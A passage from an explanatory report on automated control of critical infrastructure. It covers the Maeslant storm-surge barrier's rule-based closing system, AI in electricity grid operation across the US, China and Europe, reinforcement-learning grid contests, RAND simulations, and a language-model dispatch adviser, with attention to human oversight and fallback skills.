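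Neither figure is a count of real failures. Goorden and colleagues mention one test closure a year. Even 26 tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 11%. To show a rate below one in 100, Rijkswaterstaat would need about 300 closures without a failure, under conditions like those of a real storm.

Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not achieve a failure rate of one in 1,000 and examined how a weaker limit would affect the dikes behind the barrier. Bijl (2006), in *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering*, calculated that a rate of one in 100 would raise the water levels that the dikes must withstand between the sea and Rotterdam by up to about 20 centimetres, while one in 50 would raise them by almost 40. The agency adopted one in 100, which according to Mooyaart meant raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dike. If a storm that required closure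 came once every 25 years, the barrier would then fail to close about once in 2,500 years, compared with once in 250 years at the rate calculated in 2003.

### Trained staff return to the barrier

Rijkswaterstaat made two main changes to meet the new limit. It tied maintenance to a detailed analysis of what could go wrong, and it gave staff a formal role in repairing faults during a closure. In simplified form,

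chance of a failed closure = chance of a fault × chance that staff cannot fix it in time.

If faults would stop one closure in 10 and staff could fix nine in ten of those faults in time, only one closure in 100 would fail. The designers had removed people to make the barrier more reliable, and the agency brought them back for the same reason. The system still made the routine decision to close, but staff had to recognise faults, repair them and operate equipment by hand if necessary.

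*Maeslant Barrier* (Walraven, 2019), a presentation by a Rijkswaterstaat specialist, describes an analysis that covers staff training and expertise as well as pumps and software. The analysis contains about 9,000 basic events, including human errors and corrections, and the agency updates it twice a year. Staff take exams and practise procedures. Walraven also gives an example of an error that is hard to model: somebody tightened all the bolts too hard. Such a mistake can weaken every spare part as well as the part it would replace.

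The fallback need not cost much. Rijkswaterstaat (2023) records a contract worth about €25,000 for two members of the operating team over the storm seasons from October 2023 to April 2025. The contract covers only a small part of the team, and it means the agency buys some of its fallback from outside.

According to Mooyaart, managers still struggle to meet the limit of one in 100 and have added another way to control the system that sinks the gates. Some of the agency's own experts think the analysis misses important kinds of failure. The analysis runs to more than 1,200 pages of diagrams, and Mooyaart considers it difficult, perhaps impossible, to adapt. Failure to close accounts for over 70% of the estimated frequency of flooding in Rotterdam, so an error in this analysis matters more than an error in the analysis of most other parts of the flood defences.

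### The closure of December 2023

On 21 December 2023, during Storm Pia, BOS closed the barrier automatically at its normal threshold for the first time. The times below come from an official report, *Stormvloed tijdens storm Pia van 21 en 22 december 2023* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 01:00 | BOS paged the operating team, with closure expected at 20:10 |
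| About 03:00 | The team was complete on both banks |
| 12:10 | The port received a first warning |
| 16:30 | The port received a request to stop shipping |
| 18:30 | The signals for ships turned red |
| 20:10 | The gates floated out into the channel |
| About 21:30 | Both gates rested on the bottom |
| About 04:00 the next day | The gates had floated up again |
| About 05:00 | Shipping resumed |

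BOS controlled the whole closure. The team was there to intervene if BOS failed or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but did not need to. The water reached 3.13 metres at Hook of Holland, on the sea side, but only 2.44 metres at Rotterdam.

The team was meaningfully on the loop because it had 19 hours between the first page and the gates moving. It could also compare BOS's predictions with the forecasts of the national water centre, where people made the final estimate. The two probably shared some weather data, so the centre's forecasts were a weaker second source than the satellites were for the staff at Strategic Air Command. A fault at nine in the evening, with the gates half sunk, would have left the team much less time.

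KNMI, the Dutch weather institute, calls this the barrier's first closure for high water, but Odé (2007) reports a storm closure in November 2007, and Goorden and colleagues mention another in January 2018. Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman explain in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw* that every earlier closure was either a test or the result of operators stepping in. The government had therefore relied for 26 years on an automatic decision that it had never seen the system make in a real storm at the normal level.

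That makes the skills hard to maintain. Walraven warns that the necessary expertise is scarce and that people can often gain it only by taking part in operations. *Intergenerational transfer of engineering expertise* adds that each Dutch barrier has its own design, so experience at one may be of limited use at another. Rijkswaterstaat is exploring a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the barrier on which staff could practise handling failures they may never see at the real one.

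Goorden and colleagues report that few engineers in industry can still fully understand BOS's specifications, which are written in Z and Promela. They doubt that a software company could reuse the specifications to renovate BOS or build its successor. It is therefore easier for the agency to override BOS on a given night than to replace the system.

### What a rule-based barrier implies for AI

BOS shows that a democratic government was willing to delegate a decision on which many lives depend long before modern AI, and that a large organisation could badly misjudge the reliability of rule-based software even after checking it with unusual care. Its history is not direct evidence of how often AI fails, but a vendor's promise that a learned controller will fail only once in 1,000 times should be doubted at least as much as the reliability claims made for BOS.

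A learned controller would also have almost no real closures to learn from, so engineers would have to train it in simulation. They could still constrain it with written rules, such as the one about the dock doors, and prove that it can't break them. Such rules could prevent a dangerous sequence of actions, but they couldn't guarantee that the controller would close the barrier for the right storms.

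It would be easier to introduce learned software in the forecast. For the evening of 21 December, the national water centre predicted 3.00 metres at Rotterdam with the barrier open, right at the limit for closing. Its forecasts for the main coastal stations during the storm ranged from 3 centimetres too low to 58 centimetres too high. A learned model that reduced such errors could prevent both needless and missed closures without any change to the closing rule. But if the model then drifted and predicted levels 20 centimetres too low, BOS would follow its rules and still leave the gates open in some storms that called for closure. The team could catch the error only if it still had another forecast for comparison.

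## Artificial intelligence in the running of electricity grids

An electricity grid needs a correction every few seconds. Power lines store almost no energy, so power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When they produce too little, their generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its target, which is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe and China. If the frequency drops too far, equipment disconnects to prevent damage and customers lose power.

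Grid companies stopped requiring human approval for every correction long before machine learning. When a company announces that AI is running its grid, it helps to ask how quickly the AI's part of the work happens and whether a person or the software sends the command to the equipment.

### Four speeds of control

| Speed | What happens | How the software chooses | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
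| Milliseconds | Protection relays detect a fault, such as a tree touching a line, and open circuit breakers to cut off that section | Written rules | Choose the settings beforehand |
| Every few seconds | Automatic generation control raises or lowers the output of certain power stations | Written rules | Watch, and suspend it if necessary |
| Every few minutes | Dispatch sets how much each power station should produce | Optimisation | Supervise, and in some control rooms approve each run |
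| A day ahead | Scheduling decides which power stations to start up | Optimisation | Check and adjust the plan |

Protection relays and automatic generation control have run without human approval for decades. The first relays used magnets and springs and predate computers. At 60 Hz, one cycle of the current lasts about 17 milliseconds, and a relay and its breaker typically cut off a fault within a few cycles, before a person could react. Dispatch practice varies, and in some control rooms software sends each new target straight to the power stations unless an operator steps in. Scheduling leaves people hours to check the plan.

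The supply of data also limits what AI can do at each speed. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), which covers transmission and distribution (T&D), gives an example from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. In it, SCADA readings arrive every four seconds, while newer sensors take 30 readings a second. AI that gets its data from SCADA can't do a relay's job, however good it is, because the fault is over before the next reading.

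### How automatic generation control works

A large grid consists of several control areas, each of which agrees in advance how much power to export or import. Every few seconds, a computer in each area calculates the area control error (ACE). Leaving out a small correction for meter errors,

ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency).

Interchange is the area's net export in megawatts (MW). B, which is negative by convention, is the number of megawatts the area should contribute for each 0.1 Hz change in frequency. The factor of 10 converts B to megawatts per hertz.

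Suppose an area is exporting 450 MW instead of the 500 MW it promised, the frequency is 59.98 Hz instead of 60 Hz, and B is −100 MW per 0.1 Hz. Then

ACE = (450 − 500) − 10 × (−100) × (59.98 − 60) = −50 − 20 = −70 MW.

The area is 70 MW short, so the computer signals the area's power stations to produce more. Missing exports account for 50 MW of this, and the other 20 MW is the area's contribution to restoring the frequency.

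Now suppose a power station fails in a neighbouring area and the frequency falls to 59.98 Hz. Generators everywhere respond by producing slightly more, and the first area's exports rise to 520 MW. Its ACE is then 20 − 20 = 0, so its computer leaves the extra output in place, and the neighbour's computer makes up the loss. This one-line calculation determines which area has to fix the problem, without any discussion between them.

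The rule can still go wrong. If a meter read the frequency 0.1 Hz too low, this area's computer would order 100 MW that nobody needed, but an engineer can find such an error with a calculator. Researchers have also studied reinforcement learning for this job. Stewart and colleagues note that a badly trained controller could break the grid's limits. One way to reduce this risk is to have a physics-based check accept or reject each action the controller proposes.

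### Forecasts, inspections and advice

Most AI on the grid is used far from these fast loops. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI for planning and equipment maintenance, but only 23% used it in daily operations. Daily operations include forecasting demand, so the share of operators that let AI control equipment is probably much lower. The operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice.

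Forecasting suits machine learning because operators soon find out how wrong each forecast was and can compare it with an older method's. Stewart and colleagues report that learned models now often outperform classical statistical ones. They cite a study in which such forecasts, combined with live sensor data, reduced grid imbalances by 30% in the best case. Forecasts don't control equipment directly, but later decisions depend on them. If a forecast puts tomorrow's demand 300 MW too low, the scheduler starts too few power stations, and the faster control loops have to draw the missing power from reserves.

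Utilities also use AI to inspect equipment, for instance by searching drone photographs for damage. Entergy Louisiana, a power company, uses smart meter data to find transformers that are close to failure. According to Stewart and colleagues, the system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes, or about 90 minutes per outage. They present it as a success for "closed-loop" AI, which acts without waiting for a person, but a crew still has to replace the transformers that the software flags. The system also reroutes power automatically, but utilities did that with rule-based switches before they had machine learning. The number of prevented outages is an estimate, because nobody can know whether a transformer that was replaced early would have failed. Entergy could test the predictions by counting how many flagged transformers fail before a crew replaces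 them.

The California Independent System Operator (ISO), which runs most of the state's grid, uses AI agents daily to help review power companies' requests for permission to take equipment out of service. It receives more than 700 new requests a day from across much of the western United States, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night, the agents now examine more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flag anything unusual. These figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, who works for OATI, the company that built the system with the ISO. Khuhro calls some of the agents autonomous because an event can set them off without anyone asking. The agents produce analysis, alerts and advice, and a human reviewer makes the decision.

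Speakers at a conference panel that Khuhro describes recommended catching the problems such a system misses by comparing its results with those of older methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. As with face matching, human review works only if reviewers also check some of the cases the software did not flag.

The ISO does not yet seem to depend on the agents. Forty hours is about one working day for five people, so it could return to manual review if it kept enough trained analysts. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, takes 18 to 27 months to study how new power stations would affect the grid, and it hopes an AI tool will cut this by up to 80%. It planned a fallback from the start by letting applicants choose the conventional study, so its engineers will keep practising that method as long as some applicants choose it.

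### Does AI control the grid in China?

State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of China's network, has a large AI model called Guangming. By July 2025 it was in use at the company's headquarters and 27 provincial companies, according to *State Grid's 'AI + Guangming Foundation Model'* (2025), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CRI. The report counts more than 600 uses in six kinds of work, including planning, customer service and grid operation, so a provincial company could be using Guangming without using it to operate the grid.

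CRI also reports that a system in Shanghai built on the model can control customers' devices to within seconds. If so, this is direct control of equipment on customers' premises, but not of the grid's own breakers and lines.

The strongest claim of autonomy comes from a pilot in Xinchang, a county in the eastern province of Zhejiang. On 12 June 2026, solar panels there were producing more power than local customers could use, and the excess began to flow back towards the higher-voltage grid. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that an AI agent trained by reinforcement learning responded at once, issuing commands to stop hydroelectric units and changing how five lines were operating, which ended the reverse flow.

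Xinhua, the state news agency, does not mention whether a dispatcher approved the commands. It is also unclear who received them, since a command to stop a hydroelectric unit may go straight to the turbine's controller or appear on a screen for a plant operator to carry out. If the agent controlled the equipment without human involvement, then a learned controller ran part of a public grid, though only a small part. The lines operate at 10 and 35 kilovolts, typical of local networks, so a mistake there would be much more likely to black out a few towns than a province.

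The results are also hard to interpret. Xinhua reports that the share of renewable energy used locally rose by about 32% from a year earlier, but new local demand or different weather could also have raised it. Stopping the hydroelectric units saves energy only if a reservoir can hold the water for later. The solar forecasts were 97.2% accurate, by a measure that Xinhua does not define. If the measure includes nights, when a forecast of zero is always correct, and half the hours are dark, the accuracy in daylight was about 94.4%.

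Experts who spoke to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth describe a much smaller role for AI. Gao Hongchao, who works on a national research project, said that current law cannot assign responsibility for errors made by AI tools. He said that in a grid that puts reliability first, AI mostly helps people make dispatch decisions. The Xinchang pilot, an experiment in one county, is compatible with this description of what AI mostly does. Gao's comments also suggest that a dispatcher's approval has a legal purpose as well as a technical one, because it gives the authorities someone to hold responsible, though approval is a poor safeguard if the dispatcher cannot check the recommendation.

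Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China’s power grid?* also describes limits that better software would not remove. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies says the government wants long-term contracts to cover 90% of electricity transfers. Even if an AI system correctly predicted a shortage in one province and a surplus in the next, the grid could not redirect the power in time. The government still wants at least five specialised language models deeply embedded in the grid, power generation and other fields by 2027.

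### American research and the search for standards

On 22 July 2026, the US Department of Energy (DOE) selected 278 projects under the Genesis Mission, its programme to speed up research with AI. DOE had not yet committed money to any of them and could still withdraw, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The grid projects mostly concern planning. Arizona State University leads a team building a tool that assesses thousands of scenarios of demand, technology and extreme weather, according to T&D World's *DOE Selects ASU to Lead Genesis Mission Project for Grid Resilience Initiative*. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) leads a project on decisions in both planning and operation. PNNL (2026) describes the aim of this first phase as demonstrating and testing research methods, which is far from controlling a live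 grid.

In a later round, DOE chose Brookhaven National Laboratory to lead a three-year, $14.2 million project. According to the lab, the project's model should eventually be able to run a billion simulations in 24 hours, each testing a different way of adding new demand to the grid. Planners could not check that many results by hand, but they could rerun a sample with conventional software and compare the answers.

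DOE's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* sets an overall goal of making grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving cost and reliability by at least 10%. The effect of the added speed on human control depends on how long a decision takes now. A two-year study done 20 times faster takes about five weeks, so engineers still have time to question the result. A five-minute dispatch decision made 20 times faster takes 15 seconds, which leaves an operator little time to check it before approving it.

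PNNL is also testing AI tools with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, in a research control room. The partners hope the tools, which combine machine learning with knowledge of physics, can help operators decide, for example, where to shut off power during a wildfire. Todd Hay, a PNNL researcher quoted by AZoM, argues that people can't keep up with data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. He also wants the tools to give people the information they need to make a decision. Such information can help during a hurricane that lasts all day, but only automatic equipment can respond to a swing in demand that lasts 50 milliseconds.

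Utilities have no standard way to test whether AI is safe in all the conditions it may face on a grid. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the industry, has started an initiative called SAFERai.power to help fill this gap. According to T&D World, the initiative will define levels of autonomy and tiers of use, provide templates for documenting risks, and publish a free assessment toolkit. Its more than 25 founding members include utilities, grid operators and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Microsoft and NVIDIA are also founding members, and their sales could depend on how strict the tests are.

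### Where the Idaho laboratory sees the greatest risk

For each use of AI, Stewart and colleagues rated how bad the consequences would be if the AI failed or an attacker manipulated it. They then rated the consequences of doing without it.

| Use | If the AI fails or someone attacks it | If the utility does without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults | Moderate to high | High |
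| Controlling the grid autonomously | Highest | Moderate |

By these ratings, the case for using AI is strongest for finding faults and weakest for controlling the grid. But the ratings are the judgments of four specialists and cover only how serious a failure would be. A utility would also need to know how often each kind of failure happens, and nobody has much data on that for AI that controls a grid.

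The Idaho team recommends more human involvement where AI could do more harm. Software can text customers about outages by itself, for example, but a person should supervise AI that controls a transmission breaker. Like NIST, the team wants operators to be able to return to manual control. It also recommends that every system have an off-switch and that no AI agent have sole responsibility for a critical function.

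A second agent is much less useful if it makes the same mistake as the first. Stewart and colleagues warn that AI systems responding in unison could destabilise the grid. The American company Itron, for example, plans to add AI processors to a metering platform that supports more than 13 million devices. Switching on one kilowatt of demand might be sensible for each house, but if a million such devices did so at the same moment, the grid would need another 1,000 MW, about the output of a large power station.

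### Faster grids and the people in charge of them

Operators have good reasons to want more help. EPRI's Vikas Singhvi, one of the speakers on the panel that Khuhro describes, said that they now deal with more data and more scenarios, often with less experience of unfamiliar conditions. The equipment has changed too. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries behave differently from traditional generators, as NREL, a US energy laboratory, points out. The heavy spinning parts of a traditional generator store energy, which slows any fall in frequency. Immediately after a sudden loss of power,

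rate of fall = frequency × missing power / (2 × stored energy).

If a 60 Hz grid stores 250,000 megawatt-seconds in its spinning machines and loses 1,000 MW, its frequency starts to fall by 0.12 Hz a second. With half the stored energy, it falls by 0.24 Hz a second. If automatic equipment starts to disconnect customers at 59.5 Hz, the first grid needs more power within about four seconds to avoid disconnections, and the second within about two.

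Both two and four seconds are too short for human approval. The change is therefore a good argument for faster automation but a weaker one for AI, since a battery that follows a simple written rule can respond in a fraction of a second. The case for AI is stronger where operators have too much information to process. Congested power lines cost the United States more than $20 billion a year, according to CSIS, because operators have to use expensive power stations when cheaper electricity can't get through. Lines can carry more in cool or windy weather, and AI can estimate how much more for each stretch of line. Staff can check those estimates against measurements.

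Officials and researchers give several reasons to keep people in charge of electricity grids. CSIS warns that operators find it hard to verify a black-box model's output before acting on it. Pralhad Joshi, India's minister for renewable energy, wants human oversight and accountability to remain central to critical grid operations, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt looking at AI to improve grid management, enable predictive maintenance*. Some decisions also depend on values. The economist Zhang Shuwei told Dialogue Earth that if customers want 1,000 units of electricity and the grid has only 800, somebody has to decide who goes without, and AI can't make that choice fairer.

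Utilities can often anticipate such choices. A company that may have to cut power to prevent a wildfire usually has a weather forecast, so people have time to decide. When the grid's frequency collapses in seconds, there is no time, and automatic equipment disconnects the neighbourhoods that engineers put first on a list made in advance. People can still be responsible for that decision if they choose the list openly and review it, much as the Dutch government put the conditions for closing its barrier into law.

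To stay in charge, people must also know the work. The shortage of experienced operators is one reason to buy AI advisers, but trainees who always see the AI's answer may never gain that experience. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has already audited its utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency". A control room could reduce this risk with little extra work by having each trainee assess a few outage requests every day before seeing the AI's recommendation.

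## Simulated control of grids and of the climate

Controllers that learn to run a power grid by trial and error train on simulated networks, because their mistakes on a real grid could cause blackouts. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020), the need for simulation led to Grid2Op, an open-source simulator developed by RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage network. Researchers can use it to make the same grid fail thousands of times without affecting real customers.

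Simulations can also model systems that do not exist yet, such as a grid on which most companies use AI or a planet whose temperature someone controls.

### A contest to keep the lights on

RTE started a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. Each entrant submits a controller that must run a simulated grid in five-minute steps. A power line that stays above its limit for too long disconnects, and its current moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. The run ends as soon as any customers lose power.

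The controller can respond in two ways. It can tell power stations to produce more or less, which costs money. It can also rearrange the connections inside a substation so that current takes a different route, which costs almost nothing but involves a huge number of possibilities. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) give the formula in *RL2Grid*. If a substation joins L lines, G generators and D groups of customers, and each can connect in two ways, then

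number of rearrangements = 2^(L+G+D−1) − 2^(G+D) − 1.

With four lines, two generators and one group of customers, this comes to 64 − 8 − 1 = 55. Each further connection roughly doubles the number, which can exceed 65,000 for a single substation on the larger test grids.

The first contest, in 2019, used a grid of 14 substations. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes test runs of one to three days. In some, no overload appeared, or one disappeared by itself, so that a controller that intervened needlessly would lose points.

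The 2020 contest attracted over 300 participants and set two tasks, each with 24 test weeks. In one, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the share of renewable energy varied. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), who organised the contest, explain the scoring in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*. A controller scored 0 for doing as well as one that never acts, 80 for getting through the week, up to 100 for also cutting costs, and −100 for an immediate blackout.

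A team from the Chinese internet company Baidu won both tasks, with average scores of 59 against the opponent and 51 with the varying energy mix. No team earned any of the points for cutting costs, which left a maximum of 80. In nine of the 24 weeks with the opponent, mostly winter weeks with high demand, no controller kept its grid running to the end. Baidu's controller must therefore have blacked out its grid in at least those nine weeks. The organisers chose the weeks for the problems they contained, so these results do not predict how often it would fail in ordinary service.

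Older methods can also come close to machine learning. The runner-up in the energy-mix task scored 49, within two points of Baidu, with a program that used no machine learning. It simulated a list of 200 promising actions and picked one. All of the top ten controllers in each task, whether or not they used machine learning, simulated an action before carrying it out. The teams also wrote rules for them, such as doing nothing while every line is well below its limit. Baidu's team cut more than 70,000 possible actions to 1,000 before training its controller to choose among them.

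Marot and colleagues describe some of Baidu's moves as seemingly superhuman. According to the news article *Wanted* (Behr, 2021), the claim rested on the program's ability to handle five grid tasks at once, while the cleverest people manage three. That comparison doesn't measure how well either prevents blackouts. A fairer test would put experienced operators through the same 24 weeks with their usual tools.

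The winning controllers would also differ in how easy they are to supervise. More than 70% of the time, each of the top three made a single change to a substation and then waited. But one of them sometimes made up to 15 changes in a row, involving as many as seven substations. An operator can check a single change on its own, but would need to know what the other 14 are for to judge the first of 15. Marot and colleagues envisage AI assistants for operators rather than a fully autonomous system.

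In 2021, Jeremy Renshaw of the research institute EPRI told Behr that widespread adoption of AI in the power industry was five to 15 years away. He thought it very optimistic to expect AI to be ready to make split-second decisions in emergencies within five years. The county pilot in Xinchang, where an agent reportedly gave commands to hydroelectric units, came almost exactly five years later and did not involve such an emergency.

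### From a week to a month

Marchesini and colleagues, who include staff of grid companies in France, Britain and Germany, built a harder test on the same simulator, in which a controller must keep the grid running for a month. They tried several standard learning algorithms, with and without two rules based on what human operators do. Under the waiting rule, the controller does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. Under the restoring rule, it uses these periods to return substations to their original layout, one at a time.

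The table shows how much of the month the grid survived, on average, with an algorithm called PPO.

| Simulated grid | Learning alone | With the waiting rule | With the restoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, planned maintenance | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and surprise disconnections | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, surprise disconnections and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

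On the hardest grid, the best of these controllers lasted about eight days. One sentence of human advice often helped more than the choice of algorithm. For example, on the smallest grid, the DQN algorithm lasted 7% of the month by itself and 86% with the waiting rule. Marchesini and colleagues also tested controllers that adjusted power stations instead of substations, without either rule. None lasted more than a quarter of the month on any grid. With PPO, they did much worse than the switching controllers without rules on the smallest grid (17% against 74%) but better on the other three.

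These results come from basic methods. Marchesini and colleagues limited each training run to 48 hours, and the controllers in the table could choose from only 50 switching actions, the easiest setting. A team with Baidu's computers and more inventive methods would probably get better results.

The simulated grids are also easier than real ones in some respects. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the 118-substation grid "real-size", but Marchesini and colleagues point out that a company such as RTE may have to model hundreds or thousands of connection points. They also note that the simulator's data are realistic but invented.

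### Limits that a controller must never break

Designers can subtract points from a learned controller's training score whenever a line overloads. But a controller that only loses points may accept an overload if it gains more elsewhere. Engineers want some limits to be absolute. Marchesini and colleagues wrote two sets of limits into their test:

- The grid must always meet demand, and no part of it may become cut off from the rest. The number of violations allowed is zero.
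- Overloads, and the disconnections they cause, must stay below a fixed total over the whole run.

They then trained controllers with a common method for respecting such limits. In simplified form, the controller tries to maximise

score − λ × (violations − violations allowed),

where λ is a penalty that the training program adjusts along the way.

The method failed even on the grid with 14 substations. The controllers did poorly at keeping the grid running, still broke the limits often, and overloaded lines more severely than controllers trained without limits. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the limits made the task too hard for the controllers to learn to run the grid properly.

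Even if the method had succeeded, the controller could still have overloaded a line on a given day, because the method targets average violations over many runs. A separate check on each action is more reliable. The contest entrants did this by simulating an action before taking it, and the Idaho laboratory's researchers recommend something similar for real grids. Such a check can reject an action that would overload a line immediately, but not one that causes trouble only if a storm brings down another line an hour later, because the simulation doesn't include the storm.

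### When many operators use AI at once

In the contests, one controller ran a whole grid. On a real grid, many companies make decisions, and each could buy its own AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), of the US research organisation RAND, simulated this in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. They used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

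Their game has two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which supply groups of consumers, decide how much demand to take on. In simplified form,

generator's payoff = − cost of production − λ × mismatch,

aggregator's payoff = benefit of consumption − λ × mismatch.

Total welfare is the sum of the aggregators' benefits, minus the sum of the generators' costs, minus λ × mismatch. The mismatch is the gap between the power generated and the power used by customers or lost in the lines, and λ is a large penalty that falls on every player.

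When one player changes its decision, only its own cost or benefit and the shared penalty change, so its payoff and total welfare rise or fall by the same amount. Game theorists call this a potential game. A player who selfishly improves its own payoff also improves total welfare, so greed can't explain a bad result.

In each step of the simulation, the program cuts some players off from communication and picks one player at random. If that player still has a connection, it chooses again, with

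probability of option a = e^(T × payoff of a) / (sum of the same term over all options).

T sets how strongly the player favours the best option. Suppose T is 1 and a player has three options, with payoffs of 10, 9 and 5. It chooses them about 73%, 27% and 0.5% of the time. Now suppose that 100 options, rather than just one, have a payoff of 5. Each is still unlikely to be chosen, but the player now picks one of them a third of the time. In this invented example, the player does worse on average with a longer list of options, even though the best ones are still on it.

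Tapia and colleagues gave some players one AI advantage at a time. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting, with one, three, six, ten or twelve AI-enabled players on each side, and with AI-enabled players on only one side.

| Advantage | How the model represents it | What happened as more players had it |
|---|---|---|
| Wider choice | AI-enabled players consider every option, the others only those close to their current decision | More runs fell to a worse equilibrium |
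| Speed | AI-enabled players get more chances to decide | Runs settled at a stable level |
| Reliability | AI-enabled players are half as likely to lose their connection | Runs settled at a stable level |
| Better selection | AI-enabled players have a higher T | Runs settled at a stable level |

An equilibrium here is a level of welfare at which the system tends to stay. When players have a wide range of choices, one occasionally makes a large mistake, such as suddenly cutting most of a generator's output. The next player may be the wrong kind to compensate, may have reached its own limits, or may make another mistake. When Tapia and colleagues let every player choose freely, runs that fell to the worse equilibrium never returned to the better one.

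Players with narrow choices can make only small mistakes, which the next player can usually correct. These players kept the system stable as long as there were enough of them, but welfare improved very slowly when almost everybody had narrow choices. Adding a few more AI-enabled players sped up the improvement without much loss of stability, but adding many more made the system unstable.

The model provides no tipping point that a regulator could use. The text and captions give different numbers of adopters for some of the graphs. RAND published the study as a working paper, without formal peer review. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. Their version had a second, higher level of welfare that the original lacked, and the fall from this level is their main finding. They warn that a different algorithm might not behave this way.

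The model also contains no AI. An "AI-enabled" operator is one with a longer list of options or a different number in its formula, and the model assumes that human operators are timid. In the model, lines never overload and failures never spread. Tapia and colleagues think a central authority that could make several players act together might recover the lost welfare. Real grids have dispatch centres that do some of this coordination.

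In the model, the operators without AI keep the system steady and do not try to interpret anything. In a popular article, however, RAND gives the looser explanation that these operators struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves.

Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight and limits on what AI may decide. The simulations support the limits better, since none includes a human supervisor. In one test, AI-enabled players kept their other advantages but could choose only options close to their current decision. The runs became stable, but welfare was lower than with a few players who could choose freely. A regulator could similarly cap how much a real controller may change a power station's output in one step.

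### A cold week in Europe

RAND also looked for benefits by modelling one bitterly cold week in Europe, when heating homes strained the grid, and adding three uses of AI to the model.

| Use of AI | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Load reduction: adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings | More than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10% |
| Load shifting: moves demand to cheaper hours, for example by starting a washing machine in the evening | Hardly changed prices, but improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand |
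| Automatic control of wind turbines | Saved almost nothing |

The two useful applications act on customers' equipment rather than on the grid's lines and power stations. If the software in one office building fails, the building wastes some energy and nobody else notices. The results for a single hard week can't be multiplied by 52 to estimate a yearly total, because reserves are worth most when they are scarce.

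Savings of this kind could still create operational dependence later. Suppose a country has 2 gigawatts of reserves in its worst week and load reduction raises this to 4. If the government then lets 2 gigawatts of old power stations close because it no longer seems to need them, reserves fall back to 2 gigawatts, all of which now depend on the software. A software fault during the next cold week would leave the country with no reserves. The government could avoid this by keeping some of the old stations on standby, though this would reduce the saving.

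### Language models as advisers to dispatchers

Learned controllers of the kind in the contests produce switch settings without explaining them. A large language model can answer questions in ordinary language and explain its answers, which may suit a control room better. But by mid-2025 researchers had mostly applied such models to forecasting and document analysis and had not thoroughly studied their use for dispatch, according to *Large Language Model Powered Automated Modeling and Optimization of Active Distribution Network* (2025).

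*A large language model for advanced power dispatch* (2025) describes the Grid Artificial Intelligent Assistant (GAIA), a version of Meta's open model LLaMA2 that Cheng, Zhao and colleagues trained for power dispatch. Its training included 160,000 examples, most of them questions and answers that the team built from simulated grids with 14 to 118 connection points. GAIA can read live data from the control room and suggest, for example, which power station should produce more, but it does not control equipment.

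The team tested it on ElecBench, a set of questions about power systems, scored from 0 to 10. These are the results for dispatch.

| Model | Factual accuracy | Logic | Safety | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, largest version | 5.9 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 7.9 |
| LLaMA2, same size | 5.6 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 8.6 |

Special training improved the model's logic more than its factual accuracy, and GPT-4, a general model without such training, scored higher on everything except safety. The safety score measures whether the model follows safety protocols and refuses requests such as one for details of critical infrastructure, so a high score doesn't mean that its advice would keep a grid running. GPT-4 also helped to write the training questions and marked answers in the same test in which it was being compared. In the results for general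 knowledge, two versions of GAIA have identical scores on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

The descriptions of rare events are more useful than the scores because they show that an adviser like GAIA would help least in emergencies, when dispatchers most need it. When several lines failed at once, GAIA identified the overloads but was slow to suggest cutting off some customers to prevent a spreading blackout. When a large generator failed, its advice did not fully account for how fast the frequency was falling. When a power station meant to restart the grid after a blackout also failed, GAIA eventually produced a correct new plan, but the delay could have prolonged the outage.

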